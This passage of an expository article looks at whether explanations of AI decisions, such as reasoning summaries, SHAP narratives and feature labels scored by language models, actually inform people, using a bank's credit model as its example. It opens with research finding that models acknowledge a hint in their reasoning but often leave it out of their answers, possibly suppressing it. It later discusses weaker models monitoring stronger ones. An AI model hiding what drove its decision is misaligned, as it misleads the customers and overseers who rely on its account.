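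Customers usually see only a model's final answer, which is less informative than its reasoning. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, when the answer omits the hint, the customer doesn't learn what changed the decision.

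These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models mean little. The test also works only on models whose answers are changed by the hints. Mayne and colleagues expect it to become less useful as models improve, which is a reason to test predictions instead.

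Showing customers the full reasoning might not help them much. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained four small language models on different kinds of reasoning about questions on dates and events. Raw reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. They then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, to rate what they read:

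| Text | "I could follow each step in the reasoning without confusion" (1–5) | Mental demand (lower is easier) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R1 reasoning | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summary of it | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanation based on it | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Short correct reasoning generated by a program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The reasoning that was best for training models was the hardest for people to read, so Bhambri and colleagues recommend writing separate explanations for users. This makes sense, but another language model wrote the summaries and explanations, and the ratings do not measure whether it kept the important parts of the reasoning. A bank that shows customers a summary has to check that the summary matches the reasoning and that the reasoning matches the model's behaviour.

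### Turning attributions into stories

The bank can check a language model's description of SHAP values against the numbers, but a description can match the numbers and still mislead. For our applicant, with +17.5 for income and +2.5 for debt, the description might read, "Your income helped you most, and your debt helped a little." This repeats a mistake the applicant might have made when reading the chart. A better sentence would be "Your debt counted against you less than a typical applicant's would have." The bank would have to run the credit model again before adding that paying off the debt would raise the score to 76.

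Text can also mislead by matching what readers already believe. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they spot fake product reviews, then had a language model write explanations around the clues they mentioned, such as a lack of personal detail. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations had advantages in rated understandability over highlights of the words that influenced a classifier. However, a text written around familiar clues will sound right even if the classifier relied on others. Naveed and colleagues warn that free text can persuade people too much without helping them understand. Their ratings cannot rule this out, since the new explanations also did well on persuasiveness.

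In a September study, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people diagrams of cause and effect, one about private tutoring and one about interest rates. Half also read a direct description of each diagram, and the other half read a story with fictional characters. Software produced both texts from the same list of facts, and researchers checked them and kept their lengths within 10% of each other. Participants then answered six scored questions, for example about which variables to hold constant when measuring the total effect of tutoring.

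Readers of the stories got 91.5% right, and readers of the direct text 87.9%. The main planned analysis found no clear difference (p = 0.572), while a second analysis found a significant one (p = 0.042). A simple comparison of total scores, based on the effect size that Deng and colleagues report, would give a p-value of about 0.2, so the benefit is uncertain. The questions were also too easy to show much difference between the formats, since 76.7% of participants got all six right. The gap was largest on the two questions about total effects, where readers of the stories scored about nine points higher, but this result was exploratory.

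In a separate study, 24 people could switch between the diagram, the direct text and the story. All used the diagram or its numbers to work out the structure, and 20 used the direct text to check details such as whether an effect was positive. Stories helped some people with unfamiliar subjects, and one participant understood why leafier rice plants fall over more easily only after reading the story. But seven said that the characters or plot distracted them. A bank could offer an optional short story about a fictional borrower, but it would have to check the facts as carefully as Deng and colleagues did.

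### Language models as readers

Some explanations, such as descriptions of what goes on inside a neural network, have so many parts that researchers rely on language models to read them. A method called a sparse autoencoder splits the network's internal activity into thousands of components, each of which ideally responds to one idea, such as debt. Researchers call these components "features", the same word they use for inputs such as income, but the components are patterns inside the network.

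*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a common way to label and score them:

1. Measure how strongly the internal feature responds to each word or word fragment in 50,000 short passages, and convert the responses to a scale from 0 to 10.
2. Show a language model five of the passages with the strongest responses, and ask it to describe what the feature responds to.
3. Give the description to a second language model, which predicts the responses in ten other passages, five with strong responses and five chosen at random.
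4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and real responses.

If the real responses to the four words in "she repaid the loan" are 0, 6, 0 and 10, and the predictions are 0, 4, 0 and 8, the correlation is 0.995. The score is high because the predictions rise and fall with the real values, even though two of them are too low. This is forward simulation, except that a machine makes the predictions instead of a person.

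In *C²R* (2026), three people did a similar prediction task for 30 internal features, and their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time. Agreement may be this high partly because such tests can contain many easy cases. In *SAEBench* (2025), for example, 10 of the 14 passages for each feature are random and will usually have nothing to do with the description. In *C²R*, the scores based on people's predictions and those based on the model's had a correlation of 0.74, so the model is a fairly good but inexact substitute for people.

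A description can score highly without being good. In another version of the test, a language model sees passages with some words marked and judges whether the marked words fit the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found that non-matching passages in a public collection had more marked words than matching ones, with averages of 3.6 and 1.9. A rule that counted the marks and ignored the description reached a balanced accuracy of 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for language models that read the description. The rule had an unfair advantage because it used information about the number of marks on non-matching passages. A version without this information still scored 90.2% on new features, compared with 84.4% for the models.

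Tests with people have a similar leakage problem. The descriptions still have some value. In a test without these clues, another model's predictions correlated with the real responses at 0.331 with the right descriptions and at 0.013 with shuffled ones. Researchers who use such scores should also report the score that a rule ignoring the description would get.

### Simulated participants

Language models can also replace participants in user studies, which would let banks avoid the cost of recruiting people and the problem of participants secretly using AI to answer. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models and reproduced most of the original conclusions. The results depended on which model was used and whether it could see its earlier answers.

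In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tried 14 models on adaptations of five studies. They argue that simulated participants can rank explanations correctly even if their scores are wrong, much as two badly calibrated thermometers can agree on which room is warmer. The order is safe if

|e₁ − e₂| < |h₁ − h₂|,

where h₁ and h₂ are people's average scores with two explanations, and e₁ and e₂ are the simulation's errors. Suppose officers average 6 out of 10 with SHAP values and 7 with counterfactuals, while simulated officers average 8.5 and 9. The errors are 2.5 and 2, which differ by less than the real gap of 1, so the order is right. If the real averages were 6 and 6.3, errors that differed by 0.5 could reverse it. Simulation is therefore least reliable when two explanations are about equally good, which is when a bank most needs a test to choose between them.

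One of the five studies had this problem. Health professionals had used three kinds of dashboard to improve a model, and some of the dashboards led to similar results. Twelve of the 14 language models tended towards the same ranking as the professionals, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five.

| Task | Study | How closely language models matched people |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring answers from an explanation | Chen and colleagues | GPT-4 agreed with people (kappa 0.49) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.50) |
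| Predicting GPT-4's answers | *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* | Same prediction 59–60% of the time, with two options |
| Predicting what an internal feature responds to | *C²R* | Same prediction 97.3% of the time |
| Ranking three dashboards | Kenny and colleagues | Clear agreement for 5 of 14 models |

Language models seem to match people best when the task is to apply a stated description or rule. They are less useful for discovering how people go wrong. Because a model can define a SHAP value, an officer it simulates may never misread +2.5 as advice to borrow more, and won't be tired after forty applications. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) describes simulated users as unreliable proxies, after comparing them with people in four countries on general tasks with an AI agent. Kenny and colleagues present simulation as a complement to user testing, and *ConSim* (2025)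 also says that it does not replace studies with people. A bank could use simulation to discard the worst of twenty draft explanations, then test the remaining two or three on officers.

### Explanations that only a machine can use

A list of all a model's parameters is faithful but almost useless to people, as Chen and colleagues point out. The same objection applies to any explanation that only a machine has managed to use. Article 14 of the AI Act is about the people who oversee a system, and a high score from a language model cannot show that those people understand the explanation.

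Models may need to read explanations because people cannot read everything that needs checking. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue that weaker models will have to monitor stronger ones, so reasoning should be legible to them too. They gave weaker models increasingly long opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the weaker models could finish the problem. Across 12 strong models, the more accurate ones tended to produce reasoning that helped weaker models less (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th for helpfulness. One exception was Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the next most accurate and ranked first.

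DeepSeek-R1 came third, although people in the study by Bhambri and colleagues found its raw reasoning the hardest to follow. Reasoning that is useful to a machine can evidently be tiring for a person, so neither kind of test can replace the other.

The reply justifies adding a second requirement, but not dropping the first. Suppose a bank refuses 10,000 applications a month and has a language model check the reasons for all of them. If the model flags 100 refusals, officers benefit from being able to review those instead of a random sample. But they then need an explanation of each flag that they can understand, and the bank has to test whether they can tell a real error from a false alarm.
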